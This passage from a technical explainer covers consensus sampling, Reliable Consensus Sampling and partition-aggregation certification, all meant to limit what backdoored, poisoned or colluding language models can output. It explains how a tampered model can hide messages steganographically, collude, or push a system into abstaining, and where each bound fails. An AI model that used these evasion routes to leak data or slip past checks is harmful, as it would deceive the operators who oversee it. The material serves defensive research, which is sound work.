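| cup | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| glass | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
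| bowl | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.025 |
| boot | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.375 |

The median for "boot" is zero. If model C had always answered "bowl" instead, the median for "bowl" would have risen to 0.30, which is model B's probability. Model C can move the median only within the range of the honest models' probabilities.

*Claim.* Suppose that more than half of the models are safe and that their overlap is Δ. For any unsafe set U, the median distribution's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by Δ.

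*Proof.* Because the safe models are a majority, the median for each output lies between the smallest and largest probabilities the safe models give it. The largest is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities, so the medians over U add up to at most the sum of the safe models' risks. Each median is at least the smallest of the safe models' probabilities, so the medians over all outputs add up to at least Δ. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the claim.

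If two of three models are safe, each of those two has a risk of one in a billion, and their overlap is 0.2, the limit is one in 100 million. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution. The operator also cannot calculate the limit without knowing which models are safe, because it depends on the overlap between them.

### The algorithm and its bound

Consensus sampling replaces the median with a mean of the smallest probabilities, which is easy to sample from. Given a prompt, it works as follows:

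1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
4. If step 3 rejects y, start again. After R rejected drafts, abstain.

For the three models in the table, with s = 2, the system accepts a draft of "cup" with probability 0.200/0.300, or 67%. It accepts a draft of "bowl" 21% of the time and never accepts "boot". The probability of producing an answer is 37.5% in a single round and 76% within three rounds.

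With the setting s, the system tolerates k − s tampered models. With s = k, it accepts every draft and so returns the plain average. With s = 1, it uses only the smallest probability, as CP-Δ does.

*Claim.* For any unsafe set U, the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

*Proof.* In one round, the chance of drawing y is the mean of all k probabilities, and the chance of then accepting it is the ratio in step 3. Their product, m(y), is the mean of the s smallest probabilities. There are at most R rounds, so the system returns y with probability at most R × m(y). For any group of s models, m(y) is at most the average probability that the group gives to y, because m(y) uses the s smallest values. Summing over all y in U shows that the system's risk is at most R times the group's average risk. This holds for every group of s models, including the safest.

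Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. It is the event bound with c = R and the average of the s safest models as the reference. The proof does not require overlap or most models to be safe, and the s safest models can differ from prompt to prompt.

However, one risky model can dominate the average. If the two safest models have risks of one in a billion and one in a thousand, their average risk is about one in 2,000. If two of three models are tampered with and the operator has set s = 2, the safest pair includes a tampered model. The average risk may then be about one half, which makes the bound useless when R is 2 or more.

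The proof also assumes that each model's drafts are sampled from the probabilities it reports. Suppose a tampered service reports the same probabilities as the honest models but uses a steganographic method to choose its words. All the scores then agree, so the system accepts every draft, and a third of the answers contain hidden messages. An operator can prevent this by drawing each token itself from the reported next-token distribution, using its own random numbers. The tampered model can then favour a hidden message only by changing its probabilities, which the comparison takes into account.

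### How often the system abstains

Let Z be the sum of m(y) over all outputs. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. A tampered model can reduce Z. In the table, model C does this by giving every honest answer a probability of zero. If model C were a copy of model A, Z would be 0.875.

When most of the models are safe, the tampered ones cannot push Z down to zero unless the safe models themselves have no overlap.

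*Claim.* If s is more than half of k and some group of s safe models has overlap Δ, the system abstains with probability at most (1 − Δ/s)^R.

*Proof.* For a given output y, only k − s models can rank above the s-th smallest probability. More than k − s models are safe, so at least one safe model ranks s-th or lower. The s-th smallest probability is therefore at least the smallest probability that any safe model gives y. Since m(y) is the mean of s probabilities, including the s-th smallest, it is at least 1/s of that smallest safe probability. Summing over all outputs gives Z ≥ Δ/s.

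The full theorem is slightly stronger because it requires only k − s + 1 of the safe models to overlap. With five models and s = 4, for example, Δ is the overlap of the two safe models that agree most. Without a safe majority, there is no such limit on abstention. If two of four models are tampered with and s = 2, the tampered models can assign zero probability to every honest answer, which makes the system always abstain.

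For three models with s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones, Z is at least 0.1. The worst case is as follows:

| Rounds R | Chance of abstaining | Factor on risk in the theorem | Largest factor that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 20 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 100 | 10.0 |

The last column is lower because the system reaches a later round only if it has rejected every earlier draft. The exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z. With this much overlap, an operator can therefore allow 100 rounds and still keep the risk within ten times the safe models' average. If that average is one in a billion, the system's risk is at most one in 100 million, as it was for the median distribution.

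### Limits on what a tampered model can leak

Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information a tampered model can pass on. They show that the system's output has the same distribution as the output of this procedure:

1. Draw R drafts from the average of the s safe models.
2. Let the attacker look at all the drafts and either choose one or choose to abstain.

The attacker writes none of the drafts and can only choose among R + 1 options, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information. With R = 1 the limit is 1 bit, because the attacker can influence only whether the system answers. With R = 4 it is 2.3 bits, so sending a 67-bit number would take at least 29 answers.

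The proof uses a procedure that goes through the drafts in order and accepts a draft y with probability s × m(y) divided by the sum of the safe models' probabilities for y. This ratio cannot exceed 1, and each round returns y with probability m(y), as in the real algorithm.

The event bound also limits the chance that one long message gets through. If a picture from an honest model decodes to the 67-bit number with probability 2⁻⁶⁷, then for R = 4 the probability that the system returns such a picture is at most 4 × 2⁻⁶⁷, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

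If the secret is in the prompt, a safe model might repeat it openly, and no rule that compares models would stop that. For this case, Kalai and colleagues use maximal leakage, which measures how much an output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret. The system's maximal leakage exceeds that of the safe models by at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

### Why no rule has a better trade-off

A system can reduce its risk by abstaining more often. Consensus sampling is Pareto optimal, which means that no other rule can reduce either risk or abstention without increasing the other. The measure of risk here is a worst-case factor, which is the largest ratio, over all outputs and all groups of s models, of the system's probability for an output to the group's average probability for it.

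Any rule that never abstains has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, and only the rule that returns each y with probability m(y)/Z achieves 1/Z.

*Proof.* Every group's average for y is at least m(y), so the rule m(y)/Z has a factor of at most 1/Z. Any other rule that always answers must give some output y a probability higher than m(y)/Z. The s models that give this output the smallest probabilities have an average of m(y), so their ratio is more than 1/Z.

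For any R, consensus sampling returns outputs in proportion to m(y). Abstaining part of the time scales down every output's probability and the worst-case factor in the same proportion, so a system that answers half as often has half the factor. No rule can achieve a better tradeoff. This result applies when any s of the models might be the safe ones. An operator who knows that a particular model is trustworthy may do better by using that knowledge.

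### A test with strings of bits

The first of two experiments by Kalai and colleagues used artificial sources instead of language models. Each source produced strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit at random. The other safe source was slightly biased, so each bit was 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source also chose bits at random, but it fixed the bits at between 1 and 16 secret positions to spell out a message. An output was unsafe if those positions contained the message, whichever source it came from.

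The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each setting, with s = 2 and up to five rounds. The measured rates showed the trade-off that the theory predicts. The two safe sources have an overlap of about 0.87, and the formulas above give these rates for a typical message:

| Length of message | Unsafe, average of all three | Unsafe, R = 1 | Abstains, R = 1 | Unsafe, R = 5 | Abstains, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
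| 1 bit | 67% | 50% | 28% | 70% | 0.2% |
| 2 bits | 50% | 25% | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| 4 bits | 38% | 6% | 53% | 13% | 4% |
| 8 bits | 34% | 0.4% | 56% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 16 bits | 33% | 0.002% | 56% | 0.003% | 6% |

For a one-bit message, consensus sampling is no better than the average. A safe source produces the right bit half the time by chance, so the event bound allows the system to produce it at least that often. The method becomes useful as the message gets longer, because safe sources almost never produce a long message by chance.

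### A test with images

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Kalai and colleagues wrote 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and paired each with an invented 20-digit credit card number. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of Janus. The third used Zamir's scheme, adapted to image tokens, to hide the card number in its picture. The researchers generated five pictures from this third source for each prompt. These pictures looked no different from the other sources' pictures, but the decoder recovered the full number from all 150.

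The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the abstention rate that the theory predicts.

| Method | Returned a hidden number | Abstained | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three sources | 33% (17–53%) | 0% (0–12%) | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% (0–12%) | 37% (20–56%) | 50% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% (0–12%) | 23% (10–42%) | 25% |
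| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% (0–12%) | 10% (2–27%) | 12.5% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) | 6.25% |

The first row shows 33% because one source in three was unsafe by design. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they gave every picture the same probability p, and their overlap was 1. The tampered source put all its probability on a single picture. For any other picture, the three probabilities are p, p and 0, and the mean of the two smallest is p/2. Z is therefore one half, and the system abstains with probability 0.5^R, which gives the predictions in the last column.

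All the measured rates are consistent with these predictions. At R = 4, a system that abstains one time in 16 has about a 14% chance of answering all 30 prompts, so the measured 0% abstention rate is partly luck. More prompts would have produced some abstentions.

Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the comparison works on the probabilities of a real image model, and it does. The experiment does not test whether separately trained models overlap enough to produce an answer, which is the harder problem. Two honest models from different companies would have an overlap below 1, possibly far below, so abstention rates would be correspondingly higher.

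### Why backdoors suit the method better than jailbreaks

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. To defeat consensus sampling, the attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models. A model without the backdoor has not been trained to respond to the trigger, so its chance of giving the harmful answer stays tiny. Suppose this chance is one in a trillion for two such models, while a third model always gives the harmful answer when the trigger is present. With s = 2 and R = 10, the chance that the system gives that answer is at most one in 100 billion. The bound holds for every prompt, so it applies even if nobody has found the trigger.

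A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with any model, and the same prompt goes to all of them. Kalai and colleagues note that some "universal" jailbreaks work on many models, regardless of who trained them. For such a prompt, there may be no group of s safe models.

Even when the models do not all fail together, their risk may be too high for the bound to help. Adam Kalai suggests, as a rough figure, that a jailbreak might work on a current model 5% of the time. With a factor of 10, the bound would limit the risk only to 50%. The method is meant for outputs that an honest model would almost never produce, and it would become useful against jailbreaks only once the individual models were much safer.

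Consensus sampling protects against only some kinds of insecure code. Honest models make common security mistakes fairly often, so consensus sampling lets those through. It does protect against a specific planted flaw that an honest model would hardly ever write by accident.

### Small overlap in long answers

The main practical obstacle is abstention. After 100 choices like the one in the tea example, the overlap of models A and B is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If a tampered third model assigns zero probability to everything A and B might write, Z is half that overlap, and the system needs about 4,600 rounds for a 50% chance of answering. In each round, it draws a full draft and scores it with all the models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes a version that never abstains.

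Kalai and colleagues give reasons why overlap could improve. Differences between two models do not have to multiply throughout a long answer. If the models tend to use different punctuation styles, they differ the first time the choice comes up. After that, a good model tends to continue in the style already used, even if it would usually have started with another.

Overlap is also larger when there are few acceptable answers, as with a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula or a person's name. If two safe models answer "yes" with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, their overlap is 0.95. But short answers weaken the bound on risk. If "yes" is correct and "no" is dangerous, the two models' average risk is 7.5%, and a factor of 3 raises the limit to 22.5%. The bound works best when the safe models agree closely and harmful outputs are possible but extremely improbable.

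Kalai and colleagues compare their method with Vyas and colleagues' work on copyright, which also began with a demanding theory and led to more practical methods such as CP-Fuse. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because CP-Fuse became practical by giving up the event bound. Consensus sampling would lose its purpose if its successors did the same, because nobody can check for hidden messages by inspection, whereas a copyright holder can at least search the output for copied text.

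### Building models that overlap

A developer could also train or combine models to make them overlap. The simplest proposal is to run one model several times with different system instructions, each meant to discourage a different kind of harm. The overlap would be high, but every version would share any backdoor in the model's weights.

Kalai and colleagues see more promise in a canonical distribution, which is a common standard that all the models are steered towards for each prompt. A small model could provide it, because a model with limited abilities is unlikely to insert a hidden message or a subtle flaw. They suggest several ways to combine this small model with larger ones:

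- The large models write short hints, and the small model writes the answer with the hints in its prompt.
- The large models also act as gatekeepers, deciding whether the small model's finished answer is valid.
- The target is the small model's distribution restricted to valid answers. For a mathematical theorem, these would be the correct proofs, which the small model would rarely find without help.
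- Developers train the large models to give good answers while staying as close as possible to the small model's distribution.

The paper's experiments did not test any of these, and each needs care. A hint from a tampered model could contain harmful instructions, so the small model's risk has to be low even with that hint in the prompt. Restricting the small model to correct proofs gives an ideal target distribution, but sampling from it directly would take far too many attempts if the small model almost never writes a correct proof.

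The operator can also accept a weaker guarantee by multiplying the acceptance probability in step 3 by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. The factor in the risk bound then grows from R to 2ᴸ × R, and the leakage limit rises by about L bits. With L = 10, a draft that the original rule would accept once in 1,000 attempts always passes, and the factor in the risk bound becomes 1,024 times as large. Running 1,024 times as many rounds instead would give the same risk bound but could take 1,024 times as long.

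Kalai and colleagues justify this by arguing that real attackers are weaker than the proof assumes. An attacker who has tampered with one model but cannot see the others' probabilities may not be able to use all the freedom that the looser rule allows. They compare this with differential privacy, where systems often protect data better in practice than their proven limits suggest. An operator who relies on this argument no longer has a useful proof against an attacker who knows the other models, which is realistic when those models are public.

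### Repeated use and harms outside the bound

Risk and leakage both add up over many answers. For long hidden messages, the total risk can remain negligible. At 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per picture, the chance over a billion pictures is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Leakage is harder to dismiss, because an attacker can send a message in small pieces.

In the one-bit row of the bit-string experiment, about 70% of the outputs at R = 5 contain the attacker's chosen bit, compared with about 50% from the safe sources. Someone who collected 100 outputs with the same intended bit could recover it almost without error by taking the majority. At that rate, a 67-bit card number would take about 6,700 answers, though the leakage limit would allow a more efficient attack to finish in as few as 26. An operator can slow this down by reducing R or by limiting how many answers one user receives, but each restriction makes the system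 less useful.

Some harms do not fit the method because no single output is unsafe. If a model recommends men for senior jobs more often than equally qualified women, each recommendation may be acceptable, and the harm exists only in the overall pattern. Kalai and colleagues list such disparities among the risks that a set of unsafe outputs cannot describe. They also leave open how to extend the method to agents, which act over many steps and whose earlier outputs change later prompts.

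## An attempt to do without abstention

Consensus sampling keeps its bound on risk by abstaining when the models disagree, which they nearly always do on long answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, by Yu Cui and colleagues, proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always answers. If every draft fails the acceptance test, the system returns one of the rejected drafts. In simulations this produced far more answers from safe models, but the safety proof does not hold when the models overlap very little.

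### Two complaints about consensus sampling

Cui and colleagues first object that consensus sampling abstains too often. They argue that for ordinary work such as mathematics, programming or medical diagnosis, a system that returns nothing has failed, however safe it is. Adam Kalai is less critical of abstaining, which he calls "not the worst failure mode" in his talk.

Tests on real models support the complaint. For their whole-answer check on the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models, Narang and colleagues used consensus sampling with s = 1 and up to 64 drafts per request. The check abstained on all 64 requests, rejecting 4,096 drafts in a row, so the average acceptance rate was very probably below one in 1,000. It also answered almost no medical questions. When the models differed only in a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, it rarely abstained, but it let through more of that preference than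 the rule that falls back on the base model token by token.

The second complaint is that hostile models can make the system accept safe answers less often by giving those answers a probability of zero. In the tea example, model C always answers "boot", and the system accepts a draft of "cup" 67% of the time. This chance of acceptance, called the draft's acceptance ratio, would be 96% if C were a copy of model A.

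This attack does not weaken the bound on risk, but it makes harmless answers rarer, so harmful ones can make up a larger share of the answers that get through.

### Choosing among the rejected drafts

With k models, of which the operator assumes s are safe, Reliable Consensus Sampling works as follows:

1. Run consensus sampling for up to R rounds and return the first draft that passes. Record each rejected draft with its acceptance ratio.
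2. If all R drafts fail, shortlist the s drafts with the highest ratios, or all of them if R is no more than s.
3. For each draft on the shortlist, add up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give it. Return the draft with the largest sum.

The system has already computed all these probabilities, so the last two steps take almost no time.

Step 3 is meant to resist the attack in the second complaint. A tampered model cannot reduce a harmless answer's sum by giving that answer a very low probability, because the sum uses only the largest values. However, a very high probability from a tampered model does increase a harmful answer's sum. With k − s tampered models, every number in the sum can come from them. Consensus sampling uses the smallest probabilities to prevent this.

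The shortlist offers some protection, because a harmful answer should have a low acceptance ratio. But if R is no more than s, the shortlist includes every draft. With R = 1, the system returns its only draft whatever its acceptance ratio, which is the same as picking a model at random and using its answer.

Cui and colleagues also describe two variants. In the first, the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or continue to step 2, which halves the risk from the fallback. The second is for commercial services that do not reveal probabilities, and asks each model to score every draft instead. The event bound does not apply to the second variant, because the bound relies on each model's probabilities adding up to 1.

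### The term that the proof calls negligible

Let Z be the chance that a single round succeeds, and let ρ be the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe answer. The proof divides the risk into two parts:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

The first part is the original bound for consensus sampling. The second part covers cases where all R drafts fail. Cui and colleagues call this second part negligible because Z is above zero, so (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks exponentially as R grows.

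That is true if Z stays fixed and R can be as large as necessary. But R has to be several times 1/Z before the term becomes small. If overlap shrinks exponentially with answer length, the number of rounds must grow exponentially too, and with a modest R the term stays close to 1. The proof also gives no bound on ρ except the trivial one, ρ ≤ 1.

The term (1 − Z)ᴿ is also exactly the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, so it is negligible only when the original algorithm almost always answers and needs no replacement. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the original algorithm abstained 72% to 83% of the time.

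### An example with a long answer

Suppose models A and B make 100 choices in a row like the one in the tea example, while a tampered model C always returns the same harmful text. A and B each give that text a probability of one in a billion. The operator sets s = 2 and R = 3.

Here Z is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so all three drafts fail 99.95% of the time. Reducing the extra term to one in a million would take about 92,000 rounds. The paper's final bound also replaces R with the number of models, which is valid only if there are at least as many models as rounds. The operator would therefore need about 92,000 models with the same Z to get that bound with a negligible extra term.

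The shortlist does little to keep the harmful text out. The harmful text has an acceptance ratio of only three in a billion, but the honest drafts have tiny ratios too, because A and B assign very low probabilities to each other's long answers. The ratio is typically about two in a billion for a draft from A and one in 10¹⁴ for a draft from B. If C wrote any of the three drafts, the harmful text usually gets onto the shortlist. It then wins step 3 easily, because C gives it a probability of 1 and A gives its own answers probabilities around 10⁻⁵⁰.

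| Rule | Average drafts per request | Chance of answering | Chance of the harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a model at random | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 3 | 0.05% | at most 3 in a billion |
| Consensus sampling, no limit on rounds | 6,600 | 100% | 7 in a million |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, R = 3 | 3 | 100% | about 67% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling returns the harmful text about twice as often as picking a model at random. More rounds would eventually lower this rate, because there would be more honest drafts to choose from for the two places on the shortlist, but the rate is still around 45% with ten rounds.

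The third row shows the best possible result for a system that always answers. Kalai and colleagues proved that such a system has a worst-case risk factor of at least 1/Z, which is about 6,600 here. Consensus sampling achieves this factor if it keeps drawing until a draft passes. Reliable Consensus Sampling stops after three drafts, and in this example its risk is nearly 700 million times that of the honest models. The theorem allows a system to always answer, and a factor of 6,600 would be tolerable for harms this rare. But an operator who also wants to avoid the thousands of extra drafts has to give up the guarantee.

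The "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models show that the problem can arise without hostile intent. Each model began almost every answer with its own label. Reliable Consensus Sampling can return only a complete draft from one of the models, so nearly all its answers would begin with one of the labels.

### The simulated attacks

Cui and colleagues tested their method on simulated groups of models. They built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of three real ones: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, and Qwen3Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. They simulated unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities. They repeated each experiment 8,000 times and set s to the smallest possible majority.

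The table averages the results over different numbers of models and rounds. The paper reports how often the answer came from a safe model and how often the method abstained. The remaining answers came from unsafe models.

| Setting | System | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Safe majority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
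| Equal numbers | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Equal numbers | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

An operator who must return something would do much better with the fallback than with a random pick, at least against attackers of this kind. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe models, a random pick would return a safe model's answer half the time, while the reliable version did so 81.5% of the time. If the reliable version's first R rounds went as they did for the original, the fallback picked a safe model's draft in 87% of cases with a safe majority, 91% with equal numbers and 80% under collusion.

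However, answers from unsafe models also rose, from about 8 to 17 per 100 requests with a safe majority and from about 16 to 32 under collusion. The reliable version is a poor choice if one bad answer is worse than several refusals.

The results under collusion support the second complaint, since fewer than a tenth of the answers that consensus sampling returned came from safe models. But Cui and colleagues deliberately avoided judging the content of the answers, so these figures show only which model wrote each one, not whether it was harmful. An unsafe model's draft tends to pass the original test when safe models also assign it a fairly high probability, and the event bound still limits how often any harmful text gets through. No such limit applies to a draft that the fallback returns, so an unsafe model's answer is more worrying when it comes from the reliable version.

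The simulated attackers may also have been easier to beat than real ones. The paper describes their probabilities only as perturbed versions of the safe models' probabilities, and doesn't mention an attacker who targets step 3 by putting all the probability on one harmful text.

For a fixed number of models, the share of answers from safe models often rose and then fell as the number of rounds, R, grew. Under collusion, it peaked at nine rounds in one set of tests. Cui and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that under collusion, most drafts that pass the acceptance test come from unsafe models, while most drafts that the fallback picks come from safe ones. With more rounds, the system uses the fallback less often.

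Both systems took about the same time, with an average latency of 21.6 for the reliable version and 23.6 for the original (the paper's summary of results doesn't give the units). The difference is probably noise, since both systems draw the same number of drafts.

### Removing models after a bad answer

Cui and colleagues add a version that uses feedback to change the group of models over time. Whenever the system returns an answer, it records the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and the model that gave the answer the highest probability, which is often the same one. If someone later judges the answer unsafe, the system handles similar prompts with a group that leaves out the model that gave it the highest probability.

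This makes sense because a model that has learned to produce a harmful text gives it an unusually high probability, even when another model wrote it. In the simulations, about 90% of the models that the feedback step identified were unsafe. But mistakes can be serious in a small group. If three of five models are safe and the system drops one of those three, the safe models lose their majority, and there is no longer a limit on how often hostile models can make consensus sampling fail to accept a draft.

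Feedback also requires someone to recognise a bad answer, so it cannot help with hidden messages or well-disguised flaws in programs. The records must be reliable, since a tampered model could otherwise misreport its earlier probabilities. Cui and colleagues suggest storing them on a blockchain, although an operator who runs all the models could keep a log instead.

### Training a model on the agreed answers

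Narang and colleagues avoid abstention differently. They use a token-by-token agreement rule to write new answers to all the training prompts, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on those answers. Users interact only with this new model, which answers every request and takes no more compute to run than a single model.

In the two-label experiment, the new model ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never produced a label, almost the same result as the combined system it learned from. In another experiment, four models learned to classify users' requests, and one to three of them also learned from bad medical advice. The new models classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of answers.

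Agreement at each token can remove a label while keeping the rest of the answer, which is impossible when choosing among finished drafts. But the new model has no event bound, because its training does not limit how much more likely it is than the original models to produce a given text. As with Reliable Consensus Sampling, the evidence for its safety comes from tests, which can measure only harms that people know how to recognise.

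## Counting how many poisoned examples it takes to change an output

The event bound is useful only if at least one model is safe. An operator who collects training data from many places may not know whether one is, but may be able to estimate how many examples an attacker could have planted. Another kind of guarantee gives the number of training examples an attacker must change before the output can change, which the operator can compare with that estimate. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) prove such guarantees for language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), extends earlier work on image classifiers.

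### One model per shard and a majority vote

The earlier method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into shards using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each example into a shard number.
2. Train one model on each shard.
3. For a new input, let every model vote for a class, and return the class with the most votes.

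An example's shard number depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any of the others. The change affects only one shard and therefore only the model trained on that shard.

If the winning class leads every other class by at least 2k + 1 votes, an attacker who adds or removes up to k training examples cannot change the result.

*Proof.* At most k models change. Each can reduce the lead by at most 2, by moving its vote from the winner to a rival. After k changes, the lead is still at least 1.

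A lead of exactly 2k is enough if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different shards. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples and fix the random seed for each shard.

The guarantee can never cover more than half as many changes as there are shards. Using more shards raises this ceiling but leaves each model with less data. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, Levine and Feizi report these results:

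| Shards | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

The last column counts an image only if the vote is correct, so 1,000 shards fail even without an attack. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, 1,200 shards gave 96% accuracy and tolerated 448 changes on half the images.

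The results are far better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 shards, the ensemble reaches 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for half the test images its prediction stays the same even if the attacker changes 392 training labels. Sharing features is safe only because Levine and Feizi assume here that the images are trustworthy.

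The proof is also pessimistic because it assumes that one bad example can take full control of a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels tolerated was 26.5% higher for 10 shards with this calculation than for 1,000 shards without it. The paper's main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks, so nobody can yet apply them to a large language model.

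### Stability and validity

Unlike a classifier, which chooses once from a short list, a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, hundreds of times in a row. A vote on whole answers would rarely have a clear winner, so TPA can have the models vote on each token instead. Every model receives the same prompt and text so far, and the system appends the winning token before the next vote.

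The difficulty is that a changed token changes everything after it. If poisoning turns "Sorry" into "Sure", all the models continue from "Sure", and the votes they would have cast after "Sorry" no longer matter. Ghitu and Wicker define two properties that a guarantee might cover, for an attacker who can change up to k examples:

- *Stability* means that the attacker cannot change the output at all.
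- *Validity* means that the attacker cannot make the system produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

Replacing "Sorry" with "Unfortunately" breaks stability but does no harm. Validity allows such changes, so it usually holds against more poisoned examples, but it requires the harmful text to be specified in advance. A validity guarantee against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach", whereas the event bound covers both.

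### Moving votes to a harmful token

Suppose 100 shard models vote on the next token. "Sorry" gets 60 votes, "I" gets 30 and the harmful token "Sure" gets 10. To break stability, the attacker can move votes from "Sorry" to "I". Moving 15 votes ties them at 45 each, and moving 16 changes the output.

Making "Sure" win takes more poisoned examples. The best strategy is to move votes from the leader, "Sorry", to "Sure". After 25 moves, the two are tied at 35, with "I" still at 30, and the 26th move makes "Sure" the winner. The system therefore tolerates 24 poisoned examples however it breaks ties, or 25 if ties go against "Sure".

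The calculation changes when two tokens are well ahead of the target. Suppose they have 45 and 43 votes and the target has 12. Moving 17 votes from the leader to the target would put the target ahead of the leader, 29 to 28, but the token with 43 votes would win. The attacker has to take votes from both, and needs to move 22 to reach 33, 33 and 34. TPA handles this by lowering the leader to the level of the runner-up, then lowering both together to the level of the third, and so on until the target can win. Comparing the target with the leader alone would guarantee safety against only 16 poisoned examples, while TPA guarantees it against 21.

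Ghitu and Wicker give the result as a formula:

r = Φ + ⌊(V − Φ + 1) × s / (s + 1)⌋

Here s is the number of leading tokens whose votes the attacker must reduce, V is the number of votes each of them has once they are level, and Φ is the number the target has at that point. The brackets mean rounding down. With votes of 60, 30 and 10, s is 1, V is 60 and Φ is 10, so r = 10 + ⌊51/2⌋ = 35.

The paper presents r, here 35, as the number of changes that the system tolerates, but 26 are enough to defeat it. The formula gives the target's final number of votes, including the 10 it started with. Subtracting those 10 leaves 25, the number of moves that produces a tie. In the example with 45, 43 and 12 votes, the formula gives 34, and subtracting 12 leaves 22, which is already enough for the target to win. An operator can get the correct tolerances, 24 and 21, by subtracting the target's original votes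 and then one more. The omission looks like a slip, because the paper's method for batches of prompts does subtract the original votes.

### Several tokens, phrases and batches of prompts

To guarantee stability over several tokens, TPA calculates the limit at each position and takes the smallest. If the attacker's budget is within that limit, the first token cannot change. The models then receive the same text at the second position, so the second token cannot change either, and so on.

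Ghitu and Wicker also use the smallest limit for harmful phrases, which is more cautious than necessary. To produce an exact phrase, the attacker must win the vote at every token, so a single token that the attacker cannot force blocks the phrase.

Voting on every token is slow because the system has to wait for all the models at each one. In *phrase voting*, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the system counts identical phrases as matching votes. Five-token phrases need about a fifth as many rounds of voting. If the phrases are too long, few models agree and the guarantee becomes weak. In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees over the first ten tokens were similar to those from token voting. Later phrases were harder to change, partly because the models tended to give the same standard refusal.

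TPA can also give a *collective* guarantee for a batch of prompts, an idea from Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. Suppose five models answer three prompts, and the safe answer wins each vote by 3 to 2:

| Prompt | Models voting for the safe answer | Models voting for the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C |
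| 3 | B, D, E | A, C |

One poisoned model could reverse any of these votes, so none of the three prompts has a guarantee of its own. But no model is in the safe majority for all three, so at least one answer stays safe whichever model the attacker poisons.

To calculate this for a large batch, a program searches for the poisoned shards that would change the most answers at once. The guaranteed number of safe answers is the total minus that maximum. (Ghitu and Wicker's theorem, as printed, treats the share of answers the attacker can change as the share that stays safe.)

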